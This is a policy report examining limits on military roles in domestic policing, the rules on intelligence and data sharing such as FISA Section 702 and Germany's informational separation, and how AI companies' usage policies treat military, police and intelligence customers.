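Tennessee's governor agreed to use the state's National Guard in Memphis. A county judge ordered the soldiers out because the governor had skipped required legal steps, but he appealed and they stayed. American Oversight, a watchdog group, lists Washington and Memphis as the places where Guard members remained after the administration withdrew its federalised troops from Los Angeles, Chicago and Portland in January 2026.

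Lawyers for the administration have also stretched the meaning of the "other duty" clause of Title 32, their legal basis for the Washington deployment. The executive branch had generally treated a request under this clause as a way to put soldiers on duty, with separate legal authority needed for whatever they then did. *Tracking Domestic Deployments of the U.S. Military*, by Voss and Hickey, reports that the administration now argues the request also provides that authority. If courts accept this argument, the law would place almost no limit on the mission, as long as some governor was willing to supply the soldiers.

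Voss and Hickey's tracker for Lawfare, a publication on national security law, covers federal domestic deployments since 2017, apart from disaster relief. They write that in 2025 missions moved closer to police work and federal officials increasingly bypassed or overrode the states. For many deployments, they could not establish the legal basis, what the soldiers did, or what rules the soldiers followed.

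Even the total number of troops deployed is uncertain. The Intercept (2025) put it at 35,000 in September 2025, 15,000 more than in July. But its reporters could not tell how much of the rise was real, because the Pentagon had avoided their questions for weeks. California could prove its case because its trial included sworn testimony and internal emails. Few other deployments have been examined in that way.

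### Officers and military lawyers

In the 1980s, reluctant commanders slowed the military's move into police work. They had less influence in 2025, when the pressure came from the top of their own department. The MacArthur Park operation was first planned for Father's Day, when the park would be full of families. Major General Scott Sherman, who commanded the task force, objected. Gregory Bovino, a Homeland Security official, responded by questioning Sherman's loyalty to the country. The operation went ahead three weeks later, with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's approval and with the military vehicles kept outside the park. Sherman's objection probably made the operation safer.

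Soldiers in the task force had instructions to report any violation of the Posse Comitatus Act, and none is known to have done so. The lack of known reports is not very reassuring, because their superiors had told them that patrols and crowd control were lawful, and a soldier who accepted that training would have had no reason to report either activity.

Military lawyers normally advise commanders on such questions, and their independence is now in some doubt. Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025. The same month, US Northern Command, which runs military operations in North America, held a classified planning exercise. One option planners considered was a "limited suspension" of the Posse Comitatus Act, according to records that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, obtained through a lawsuit. Military planners are supposed to consider unlikely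 options, and considering one in an exercise does not mean deciding to use it. Still, no statute lets the armed forces suspend the act.

The administration has also given military lawyers civilian jobs. Some have prosecuted civilians in cases with no military connection, and others have served as immigration judges. Angeloni and Tremitiere (2026) point out in *The Dangers of Military Intervention in Civilian Law Enforcement* that these lawyers remain under military command and discipline while doing this work. A prosecutor plainly helps to execute the laws, so the practice strains the ban even though no armed troops are involved.

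### Mexico's constitutional change

Courts in Mexico defended the legal separation between soldiers and police for several years, until politicians changed the constitution. President Felipe Calderón began sending large numbers of troops against drug gangs in 2006, and later presidents kept them deployed. At the time, the constitution limited the armed forces in peacetime to functions directly connected with military discipline, although judges had allowed them to help civilian authorities on request. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a law that would have given the army's policing role a permanent legal basis.

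Under the next president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, a 2019 constitutional amendment instead created a National Guard to replace the federal police. The amendment made the Guard a civilian body under the security ministry, but most of its early members came from the army and navy. A temporary provision also let the president use the armed forces for public security for five years while the new body developed. Congress later extended that period to 2028.

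In 2022 Mexico's Congress passed an ordinary law that moved control of the National Guard to the defence ministry. The Supreme Court struck down the transfer by eight votes to three in April 2023, because the constitution required the Guard to be a civilian force. López Obrador's coalition won the 2024 elections by a landslide, and that September Congress amended the constitution to make the Guard a force of military personnel with police training under the defence ministry. The amendment also loosened the limits on what the armed forces may do in peacetime, so they may now do whatever the constitution and the laws assign to them.

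A constitutional limit of the German type therefore held against ordinary legislation, but not against a majority large enough to amend the constitution. Voters had known about the plan, and many trusted soldiers more than their local police, who were often underpaid or colluding with the gangs. But the arrangement, which politicians first offered as temporary help, has become permanent, leaving less reason to build a civilian force that could take over.

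### Do military patrols reduce crime?

The public case for using soldiers as police usually rests on crime. In *The Militarization of Law Enforcement* (2021), Gustavo Flores-Macías and Jessica Zarkin distinguish two things that often share a name: police who equip and organise themselves like soldiers, and soldiers who take over police work. They find that the line between the police and the military has badly blurred across Latin America, and argue that using soldiers as police has harmed public safety, human rights and police reform.

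Comparing countries or cities can't settle the matter, because governments tend to send soldiers where violence is already bad or getting worse. Mexico's homicide rate more than tripled between 2007 and 2018, for example, but nobody knows exactly how it would have changed if the army had not been deployed.

Robert Blair and Michael Weintraub avoided this problem with a randomised trial in Cali, one of Colombia's most violent cities. Their paper, *Little Evidence That Military Policing Reduces Crime or Improves Human Security* (2023), describes repeated army patrols of crime hot spots in late 2019. The patrolled blocks were chosen at random, so any later difference between them and the unpatrolled blocks should come from the patrols. The researchers used official crime records, surveys of more than 10,000 residents, and reports from civilians who observed the patrols.

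The study found little or no credible evidence that the soldiers' patrols reduced crime or made people feel safer during the patrol period. Crime probably rose on the patrolled blocks after the soldiers left. Residents there also reported more abuse, mostly by police officers rather than soldiers, though official complaint records did not show an increase.

This is the best available evidence, but it comes from one city and a fairly short programme. A permanent garrison might have better or worse effects. The trial also tested routine patrols against ordinary crime, so it is weak evidence about a riot that has overwhelmed the police. Angeloni and Tremitiere, who strongly oppose military policing, accept that troops have sometimes been necessary in such extreme cases.

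Weak results have not made the policy unpopular. In another study, Flores-Macías and Zarkin showed a nationally representative sample of Mexicans pictures of security personnel, randomly varying features such as uniform, weapons, gender and skin colour. Military weapons and uniforms made people expect the personnel to be more effective and more respectful of civil liberties. Politicians can therefore gain from sending soldiers whether or not crime falls, which helps explain why elections alone have not restored the limits.

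### Military equipment without soldiers

The police can also acquire military capabilities without involving soldiers, and American law encourages them to. In 1990 Congress let the Pentagon give surplus equipment to federal and state agencies for drug enforcement. In 1996 it opened the scheme to police work in general, with a preference for work against drugs and terrorism. The scheme is known as the 1033 programme, after the section of the 1996 act that expanded it. Police departments pay for shipping and upkeep but not for the equipment, which ranges from filing cabinets and tents to rifles and mine-resistant trucks. The Pentagon has handed over property that originally cost more than $7 billion.

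The Posse Comitatus Act does not cover military equipment transferred to police, because the people who use it are police. The limits on these transfers come mostly from executive orders, which have changed with each president. After police in Ferguson, Missouri, met protesters with armoured vehicles and rifles in 2014, President Obama banned the transfer of some items and recalled those already handed out. Trump lifted the restrictions in 2017, Biden restored many of them in 2022, and Trump dropped them again in 2025 and told officials to give police more surplus equipment.

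Two studies published in 2017 seemed to support the programme. The better-known one, by Vincenzo Bove and Evelina Gavrilova, estimated that a 10% increase in the value of equipment prevented about six crimes per 100,000 people. Because police who expect more crime may ask for more equipment, Bove and Gavrilova based their estimate on changes in national military spending, which affect how much surplus is available, combined with how often each county had received equipment in the past.

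The estimated reduction in crime depended on public inventories that did not reliably show what each department had held in each year, because equipment that a department returned or passed on could disappear from later versions. Older records also grouped much of the equipment by county, so a sheriff's rifle could be matched to the crime rate of a city whose police never had it. *Counterevidence of Crime-Reduction Effects from Federal Grants of Military Equipment to Local Police* (2021), by Anna Gunderson and five co-authors, repeated the analysis with newer and more detailed data and did not reproduce the reduction.

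Kenneth Lowande's *Police Demilitarization and Violent Crime* (2021) used a different method to reach a similar conclusion, that losing military equipment had little or no detectable effect on violent crime or officer safety. Lowande assembled 3.8 million archived inventory records and found that most of the variation in what departments held came from sources that the earlier studies had missed. Lowande then used Obama's recall as a natural experiment, comparing changes over time in the several hundred departments forced to give up equipment with changes in departments that kept similar items.

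The recall also has a weakness as a test, because the returned items included more than 1,600 bayonets, which few people would expect to affect murder rates. Lowande's result is therefore better evidence about the banned items than about rifles or armoured trucks. But anyone defending the programme as a way to cut crime now needs new evidence.

Poor records also caused trouble for the programme's managers. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, invented a law enforcement agency and applied for equipment in its name. The Pentagon approved the application, and the investigators collected more than 100 controlled items worth about $1.2 million, including night-vision goggles and simulated pipe bombs.

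## How well have the limits on sharing information held?

Information that the military passes to the police leaves less of a trace than equipment does. When the Pentagon gives a police department an armoured truck, the truck moves from one inventory to another and people can see it in the street. With information, an army can send the police a copy of a file and keep the original, or send only a conclusion, such as a name and an address. No soldier has to be there when the police act on it, and the officer who knocks on the door may not know which agency picked the name.

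Agencies can share an AI model's output as they share other information, so the rules on information sharing are a closer precedent for AI than the rules on troops and trucks. The main legal tool is purpose limitation, under which an agency that gathers data for one purpose may not use it for another without separate authority.

### Armies that kept files on citizens

In the late 1960s the US Army expected to be sent into more cities to put down riots, and its intelligence branch began collecting information on possible troublemakers. The programme soon went far beyond riots. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, the Army monitored and infiltrated civil rights organisations, anti-war demonstrators and women's liberation groups. It ran about 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence captain, exposed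 the programme in a magazine article in January 1970.

Some of the people under surveillance sued. In Laird v. Tatum (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four. The majority held that people could not sue merely because the Army's files discouraged them from speaking out. Plaintiffs had to show a specific harm, or the threat of one, which is difficult when the files are secret. Press coverage and Senate hearings did more than the courts to restrain the Army. In 1971 the Pentagon restricted the collection of information about people unconnected with the military, and the Army ordered its units to destroy their files. But the Army had exchanged reports with the FBI and local police, and it could not destroy their copies.

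After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the Pentagon created a database called TALON for reports of suspicious activity around its bases. In December 2005 NBC News revealed that it held reports on peaceful protesters, including people who had met at a Quaker hall in Florida to plan a protest against military recruiting in schools. Pentagon rules required staff to review such reports within 90 days and decide whether to keep them. In 2007 the department's inspector general found that staff had not done this. Their software could not identify which reports concerned Americans or were due for review, and analysts could not delete entries. The Pentagon closed the database that year.

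The Dutch army set up a data centre in March 2020 to study how the coronavirus was affecting society. Its staff followed Dutch citizens and groups on social media, including critics of the lockdown, although the army had no general authority to gather intelligence on people at home. The newspaper NRC exposed the work in November 2020, and the defence minister stopped it within two weeks.

Each of these programmes began with a believable reason. Bases do face threats, and soldiers who may have to help in an emergency need to know what is going on. But the staff collected far more information than those reasons justified, and outsiders had to stop them. A law like the Posse Comitatus Act offered little protection, because these soldiers mostly watched and wrote reports.

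### The wall between intelligence and criminal investigators

Limits on sharing can also do harm, and the best-known example comes from the FBI. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 lets the bureau wiretap someone if a special court, sitting in secret, finds probable cause that the person is an agent of a foreign power. This can be easier than meeting the requirements for an ordinary criminal wiretap, and judges and Justice Department lawyers worried that prosecutors would use FISA to get around those requirements. In 1995 the department issued procedures for contact between intelligence investigators and prosecutors, which allowed them to share information under certain conditions.

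The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, reported in 2004 that officials had misunderstood and misapplied these procedures almost from the start. One Justice Department office became the gatekeeper for everything that went to prosecutors. FBI agents came to believe they could not share intelligence even with colleagues who worked on criminal cases, a barrier people called "the wall".

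In August 2001 the FBI learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, who would become one of the hijackers, was in the United States. An analyst at headquarters asked the New York office to find him, and labelled the request an intelligence matter. A New York agent who was investigating the bombing of the warship USS Cole, a crime with links to al-Mihdhar, wanted to join the search. Headquarters told the agent to stay out. The agent replied in an email that "someday someone will die". A single inexperienced agent was given the search and had not found al-Mihdhar by 11 September.

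The commission concluded that headquarters had misread the rules. The criminal agent could have searched for al-Mihdhar under the existing Cole investigation, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had already approved passing on its information. Nobody knows whether a better search would have stopped the attacks, though the commission thought that detaining al-Mihdhar and a companion could have derailed the plot. The commission also described failures unrelated to the wall. For example, the CIA had known since early 2000 that al-Mihdhar held a US visa but did not put him on a watchlist until August 2001.

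The case is therefore stronger evidence against rules that staff cannot understand than against separating the two kinds of work. People who fear breaking a complicated rule may stop sharing information that it allows them to share. Congress loosened the rule in October 2001 by letting the government use FISA if foreign intelligence was "a significant purpose" of the surveillance. A year later, a special appeals court held that FISA had never required the wall.

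### FBI searches for Americans

With the wall gone, the main worry became that police investigators would use intelligence data too freely. In 2008 Congress added Section 702 to FISA. It lets the government make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. Instead, the FISA court approves the general procedures once a year. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, reported about 350,000 targets in 2025 (ODNI, 2026).

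The targets must be foreign, but some of them write to Americans, so the government collects those Americans' messages too. FBI staff can then search the data for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. The government argues that such a search only sorts messages that the agencies already hold lawfully. Critics reply that police would need a warrant to get the same messages directly from the American.

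The FBI may receive data only on targets relevant to its own full national security investigations, so it received data on about 3% of targets in 2025. But the bureau does both intelligence and police work, and until 2024 it was the only agency that could search the data purely for evidence of a crime. In 2018 Congress told it to get a court order before reading the results of some of these searches. It never applied for one, although the Justice Department reported several violations. When the department reported that FBI staff had gone three months without searching for Americans purely to find evidence of a crime, the court said this "strains credulity".

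The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) describes some of the improper searches from 2020 and 2021, including searches for people arrested around the protests of summer 2020, members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Many of the improper searches came from "batch jobs", in which a user enters a long list of names with one shared justification, so one mistake can produce thousands of violations.

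The software also caused unintended violations. FBI systems searched several databases at once and included the Section 702 data unless the user excluded it, so some agents searched foreign intelligence without knowing it. The bureau had set the systems up this way so that agents would not miss a warning of an attack.

The FBI changed this default in the summer of 2021, and further changes followed. The table lists these changes alongside ODNI's counts, which run from December to November and cover citizens, permanent residents and some American organisations.

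| Year to November | FBI search terms for Americans | Main changes during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 3 million | Users must opt in to Section 702 data; lawyers approve batches of 100 or more; users write reasons in their own words |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Senior officials approve searches for politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Users give reasons before the search; lawyers approve all batches; repeated carelessness has consequences |
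| 2024 | 5,518 | Lawyers approve nearly every search for an American; the Justice Department audits them all |
| 2025 | 7,413 | The FBI plans to fold its separate audit office into another division |

Large batches of searches inflated the 2021 figure and so exaggerated the fall in 2022. According to *FBI Warrantless Searches of US Persons under FISA Over Reported* (2022), about 1.9 million of the 2021 search terms came from batches that the FBI ran after foreign hackers tried to break into American infrastructure. The terms related to possible victims, and the Justice Department found that the searches complied with the rules. If one term in a batch relates to an American, the FBI counts every term in it. Without those batches, the 2021 figure would still have been roughly a million, so the new default probably made a large difference.

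The next big fall came after April 2024, when Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for an American, except in emergencies. The FBI chose to let only lawyers give this approval. Congress also banned searches made purely to find evidence of a crime, except in emergencies or when evidence must be disclosed in a court case. The same FBI employee may search the data for foreign intelligence but usually not for an ordinary criminal case, so the ban is a role restriction within a single agency. To enforce it, the software asks users for the purpose of each search and blocks those they mark as purely criminal, which prevents honest mistakes but doesn't stop a user who gives a false purpose.

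In the year after the 2024 law, Justice Department lawyers reviewed 9,089 logged searches for Americans and found that 127 broke the rules. Of these, 68 failed the legal standard, which requires specific facts suggesting that a search will find foreign intelligence. More than half of the 68 resulted from typing errors, and 18 lacked a sufficient factual basis. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that the widespread improper searches of earlier years appeared to have stopped, but that one year was too short to show whether this would last.

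The approvals may have made agents too cautious. Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the inspector general that agents might now be avoiding searches they ought to make, and might miss a threat. This resembles what happened with the wall, but the evidence is anecdotal. ODNI also attributes part of the decline to "individual caution". The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together reported 7,724 search terms for Americans in 2025, slightly more than the FBI.

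### Searches that nobody counted

The figures for 2024 and 2025 are also incomplete. In August 2024, Justice Department overseers found that the FBI had been using a filtering tool to search Section 702 data without following the new law. Agents recorded no reasons and obtained no approvals, and nobody counted or audited the searches, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026). The department told the FISA court that it had switched the tool off in early 2025.

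A similar problem came up again in March 2026, when a FISA court judge reportedly objected to filtering tools used by the FBI and other agencies. The ruling was still classified in April, and the public learned of it only through the New York Times (The American Prospect, 2026). The Brennan Center says the Justice Department seems to have approved the FBI's second tool.

The high compliance figures therefore apply only to the searches that the FBI logged. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told Congress in January 2026 that nobody knows how many searches agents made with the first tool, or how many broke the rules (Goitein (2026)). A later audit cannot establish either number if the FBI kept no record of the searches.

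The argument over these tools is partly about what counts as a search. FISA defines a query as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve messages. An analyst who filters a foreign target's messages by correspondent can end up reading an American's emails, just like an analyst who typed in that American's name. An AI assistant could cause the same problem if an analyst asked it to describe everyone a target had written to. The analyst would learn about Americans without entering any of their names, so a rule that depends on the search term might not apply.

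### Where Section 702 stands now

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 because Congress did not renew it, but the surveillance continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that court approvals already in force remain valid until they run out. The latest runs until 17 March 2027. If Congress does nothing before then, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target.

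Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to restore the law before the new Congress takes office. Democratic support for it collapsed in the spring, when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead ODNI briefly. Such appointments make internal controls less reassuring, because the president can replace the people who run them.

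Supporters of Section 702 have a serious case. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under it (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). Most reformers would let agencies keep collecting foreigners' messages but require a warrant to search them for information about Americans. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include the renewal in the annual defence bill.

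A federal trial court has held, in United States v. Hasbajrami, that such searches ordinarily require a warrant. EFF, a digital rights group, called the decision a landmark, though it does not bind other judges and the court let the prosecution keep its evidence.

### Buying data without a warrant

Agencies can avoid many of these rules by buying information. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of a customer's location records. In June 2026, in Chatrie v. United States, the Court applied the same reasoning to shorter periods. The government argues that these rulings apply only when it compels a company to hand over data, so it sees no need for a warrant to buy similar phone-app records from a data broker.

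The armed forces also buy personal data. Just Security recounts press reports that US Special Operations Command bought location data from several apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several military branches have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that in some cases includes people's browsing histories. The Pentagon does not count such purchases as "mass domestic surveillance", so an AI contract that bans it may not cover them.

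An advertiser that buys location records cannot arrest anyone or put them on a watchlist, as the American government can. The Carpenter ruling also rested on how much these records reveal about a person's life, and selling them does not change that. Both points count against the defenders' argument that it would be odd to forbid only the American government to look at records that advertisers and foreign governments can buy.

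No general statute stops agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 that would have banned some of these purchases, but the Senate never took it up. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology argue, in a brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), that existing law does not adequately protect Americans from AI surveillance, partly because it allows these purchases. The intelligence agencies adopted their own framework for bought data in 2024, promising extra protection for sensitive data, but it largely leaves each agency to decide what is sensitive and which protections to apply.

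One military agency set a stricter default. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told Congress in January 2021 that it kept location records from phones in the United States in a separate database, which staff could search only with special permission. It had granted that permission five times in two and a half years. This suggests that an intelligence agency can work without routine access to such records, but the DIA chose the rule itself and could drop it.

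Large language models can get more out of such data than older software, which mostly linked records that shared an identifier, such as a phone number. The models can read posts and transcripts, and can sometimes identify an anonymous writer from the content and style of their writing. Just Security gives the example of an analyst who asks which people in a dataset are likely to join a protest against ICE.

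### Germany's informational separation

German constitutional law treats each new use of personal data as a separate interference with people's rights, which needs its own justification. In April 2013 the Federal Constitutional Court applied this idea to a counterterrorism database that police forces and intelligence services shared. The court set out a principle of informational separation, under which police and intelligence services may not exchange personal data unless an especially important public interest justifies it.

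The court reasoned that intelligence services may act on weaker evidence than the police partly because they cannot arrest anyone. If everything these services collect were freely available to the police, the police would gain the wider powers of a spy agency and keep their own.

The court still let the database continue, because it worked mainly as an index. An officer who searched for a suspect normally saw only basic details and had to request the rest from the agency that had made the entry. The judges struck down some features that went further, including entries on people who had contact with a suspect but did not know of any link to terrorism. They also required full logs, outside data protection audits at least every two years, and regular reports to parliament and the public.

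In a 2016 case about the federal police, the court held that data from intrusive surveillance may be passed to another agency only if that agency could lawfully have collected it for the new purpose by equally intrusive means. This test is probably the clearest working version of purpose limitation. It would have stopped American police from using intelligence data to avoid a warrant, but it still allows sharing in an emergency that would itself have justified the surveillance.

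In February 2023, the court struck down laws in Hesse and Hamburg that allowed police to use automated data analysis. Hesse's police used a system from the American company Palantir that combined their separate databases. The court held that automated analysis can interfere with people's rights even when the police already hold all the data lawfully, because it can produce new knowledge about them. The more data the police combine and the more open-ended the method, the stronger their grounds must be. The judges said self-learning systems posed a particular risk.

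The ruling struck down Hamburg's law but did not ban the software. It gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to rewrite its own law, and let Hesse's police keep using the system under tighter conditions in the meantime. The court was also slow, since Hesse had started using Palantir's software in 2017. But the people who brought the case only had to show that the police were reasonably likely to analyse their data, not that they had already done so. In the United States, Laird v. Tatum makes it much harder to bring a challenge that early.

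### Number-plate networks and their logs

Search logs provide some of the best recent evidence of how police share data. Thousands of American police departments use Flock Safety's number-plate cameras, and many let other departments search their records. The system logs each search and the reason the officer typed in. In May 2025, 404 Media published an analysis of logs that researchers had obtained through a public records request to the police in Danville, Illinois. The logs covered departments across the country and contained more than 4,000 searches that local officers had made for federal agencies or with an apparent link to immigration enforcement.

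Federal immigration agents had no contract for Flock's licence plate camera network at the time, but they could ask a local officer to search it for them. Illinois law forbids police to share plate data for immigration enforcement, yet officers in other states had run searches that included cameras in Illinois. Later that year, state officials found that Flock had also given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data in a pilot programme. The company then paused its pilots with federal agencies.

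The logs were useful because outsiders could read them. Each department had access to its own records, but few seem to have checked them for this purpose. At the FBI, likewise, Justice Department reviewers and the FISA court found most of the improper searches, while the bureau's own audit office has been short of staff since it opened in 2020.

Logs can also fail to show who made a search or why. In Illinois, a federal drug agent used a local detective's password to make immigration searches, so the log recorded the wrong person. Officers can enter a reason as vague as "investigation", and they have more reason to do so once they know that journalists read the logs. The FBI had a milder version of this problem when it let staff choose a justification from a menu. The FISA court doubted that a menu choice could count as a statement of facts, and the bureau switched to written explanations.

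Flock responded to the reports by adding filters that block searches when an officer gives a reason the state bans, such as immigration. It also took some states, including Illinois, out of its national search tool. The second change is likely to work better, because it does not depend on what the officer types, but departments can still decide whom they share with directly. In October 2025 the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights reported that at least eight police agencies in Washington state had opened their networks to the Border Patrol. The Border Patrol also appeared to have searched the networks of at least ten departments that had not explicitly given it access.

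## What do AI companies' own policies let soldiers, police and intelligence agencies do?

Flock's filters are rules for the police that a private company wrote and can change. The developers of frontier models also set rules for their customers, in usage policies that apply to government agencies unless the developer agrees otherwise. Most of the clauses are use restrictions, which apply regardless of who the user is, and only a few depend on the user's role. When a developer treats a government agency differently, it usually does so through an exception, and it publishes little about the terms.

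### Six policies compared

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban anyone from using the company's services to develop, buy or use weapons, and require its approval for any national security, police or intelligence use. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* dates from December 2024, and version 2.0 of Microsoft's code of conduct for its business AI services from April 2025. The maker of Grok, previously called xAI, now publishes its policy as SpaceXSI (2026). Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* covers a family of open-weight models released in April 2025.

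| Policy | Military use | Weapons | Surveillance | Police use | Exceptions for governments | Stated enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Needs approval | Bars development, purchase and use | Bars unauthorised profiling and live biometric identification in public | Needs approval | Case by case, under written terms | Monitoring, loss of access, appeals |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No general ban, but bars battlefield management | Bars design, production and targeting | Bars tracking people without consent | Bars decisions on whom to investigate, arrest or charge | Contracts fitted to an agency's mission and legal powers | Monitoring, warnings, limits, suspension |
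| Google, December 2024 | No clause | No specific clause | Bars tracking people without consent | No clause | Only a general one for public benefit | Automated and human review, account limits, appeals |
| Meta, April 2025 | Barred | Bars weapons development | Bars espionage | No clause | On request | None for downloaded copies, which Meta cannot see |
| Microsoft, April 2025 | No clause | No specific clause | Bars persistent tracking without consent | Bars some face recognition | Some for police, courts and governments | Loss of access |
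| SpaceXSI, August 2026 | No clause | Bars weapons of mass destruction | Bars espionage and stalking | No clause | None published | User reports, suspension |

Where a policy has no clause on soldiers, its general bans still apply, and some of them, read literally, would rule out much of what an army does. SpaceXSI tells users not to "critically harm" human life or engage in espionage, yet the Pentagon has put Grok on its internal platform. The government contract may override the published policy, or both sides may read those bans as covering only unlawful acts. Either way, a soldier could not tell from the public text what the company permits.

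The bans on tracking can distinguish the Marines' media digest from the police digest of a protest, regardless of who requested them. A summary of foreign press coverage of a Marine unit tracks no individual, so Anthropic, Google and Microsoft would probably allow it. OpenAI would have to approve it, and Meta's ban on military use would cover it unless Meta agreed to an exception. Compiling a list of people who plan to attend a march involves tracking their online activity and associations, which Anthropic forbids, and Google's shorter ban on monitoring people seems to cover it too. Both companies might allow an estimate of the crowd's size.

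But the same clauses would stop a military analyst from following a foreign general's posts. A tracking ban that applies to everyone needs an exception for such work, or the agencies that do it will use another model.

### Clauses that depend on the user

Microsoft's code of conduct has the clearest role restriction. It forbids face recognition "by or for a state or local police department in the United States", which also covers contractors who run searches for the police. Other customers, such as banks, may identify people by their faces if Microsoft approves them. The clause does not mention federal agencies, so an ICE agent and a city detective could come under different rules when searching for the same person.

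In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police departments until a national law governed its use. In 2024 the company restated the ban in its terms for Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells OpenAI's models. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*, an earlier version of those terms had barred all users, including US police, from identifying people by their faces.

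Microsoft also grants permissions by role. Customers may not infer sensitive information about people, such as their religion, without explicit consent, but police, courts and other government bodies may do so lawfully if they answer to judges in a country with a fair and independent judiciary. That condition would be sensible in a statute but is awkward for a company, because the code doesn't list the countries that qualify and somebody at Microsoft would have to decide.

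Whether OpenAI requires approval depends on the purpose of the work, which often reflects the agency's role. The previous version of its policy, from October 2025, required approval for national security or intelligence purposes, according to the summary in ConductAtlas' *Usage Policies*. The new version adds law enforcement. An approval covers only the named partner, use and conditions, so permission for an army's intelligence staff would not extend to its military police.

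OpenAI explains what it will approve in its published principles for national security partnerships, not in the approval rule itself. These principles rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade the law or oversight. OpenAI may still support offensive military operations and help with targeting, subject to closer scrutiny. People need not approve each action a weapon takes, provided they have made informed decisions about matters such as the type of target, the area and the duration.

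The surveillance ban in these principles is partly a role restriction, since it applies to a government watching people within its own jurisdiction but not to foreign intelligence. It covers "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring. This wording ties the ban to existing law, which weakens it where the law is permissive. If an agency may lawfully buy location records without a warrant, it can argue that its analysis of them is authorised. Other parts of the ban, such as the rule against retaliating against people for lawfully exercising their rights, do not depend on authorisation.

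OpenAI expects its decisions on particular projects to build up into "case law". Courts publish their judgments so that others can rely on and criticise them. OpenAI, by contrast, promises to share its precedents within the company and to announce any resulting changes to the principles, so outsiders would have to guess how it had applied the principles.

Anthropic's police clause prohibits anyone from using its Claude models to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest, charge or sentence. The rule depends on the task, so a consultancy that uses Claude to rank suspects for a sheriff breaks it just as the sheriff would, while the sheriff's staff may use Claude for legal research. Anthropic's ban on tracking people also covers the "analysis of previously collected data", so it seems to apply to location records that an agency has bought.

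### How three companies loosened their limits

OpenAI banned all "military and warfare" uses until 10 January 2024, when it replaced the ban with narrower rules against developing or using weapons and harming people. The Intercept noticed the change two days later. OpenAI's changelog said only that the update made its policies clearer and added guidance for particular services. Anna Makanju, then an OpenAI vice-president, said at Davos that the blanket ban had made people think the company forbade work it supported, such as building cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon.

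There was a reasonable case for the change, because a ban on all military use covers an army-run veterans' hospital as well as a missile battery, and a ban on weapons is closer to what most people worry about. But outsiders could check compliance with the old rule, since they can usually find out whether a company has a military customer. It is much harder for them to find out what that customer does with the model.

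Meta kept its ban on military use but made exceptions. Its *Use Policy* for Llama 3 prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses. In November 2024 Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, announced that American defence and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama anyway. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an older Llama model without permission. The Llama 4 policy, released five months after the announcement, still has the ban, so anyone who reads only that document would conclude that the US Army may not use the model.

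In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites government agencies to write in about prohibited uses and promises to consider each request. Licences for open-weight models raise separate difficulties, because someone who has downloaded a model can use it without asking permission.

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It applied to Google's own conduct more than its customers'. Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who heads its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

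All three companies changed their rules without needing anyone else's consent. A legislature must vote to lift a restriction on soldiers, but a company can lift one by editing its published policy. It can tighten its rules just as quickly, as OpenAI did when it added police work to its approval rule.

### Anthropic's exceptions for government customers

Anthropic's general bans would stop an intelligence agency from doing much of its normal work, so the company changes them by contract. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, already allowed this. The current version lets the company tailor the restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges that the contract's limits and Anthropic's safeguards are together enough to control the harms that the general policy addresses.

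Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes an early set of exceptions. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, for example to combat human trafficking, uncover covert influence campaigns or warn of possible military activity. The bans on disinformation, weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations stayed in place. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2 in Anthropic's own risk-ranking scheme, so they would not automatically extend to a more dangerous model.

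This is a full role restriction, because an agency needs both Anthropic's agreement and legal authority for foreign intelligence, and it loses the permission when it turns to other work. Compliance is hard to check. Anthropic's terms for US government buyers, which the reseller Carahsoft publishes, require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use the service, but an agency that handles secrets may not be able to disclose much.

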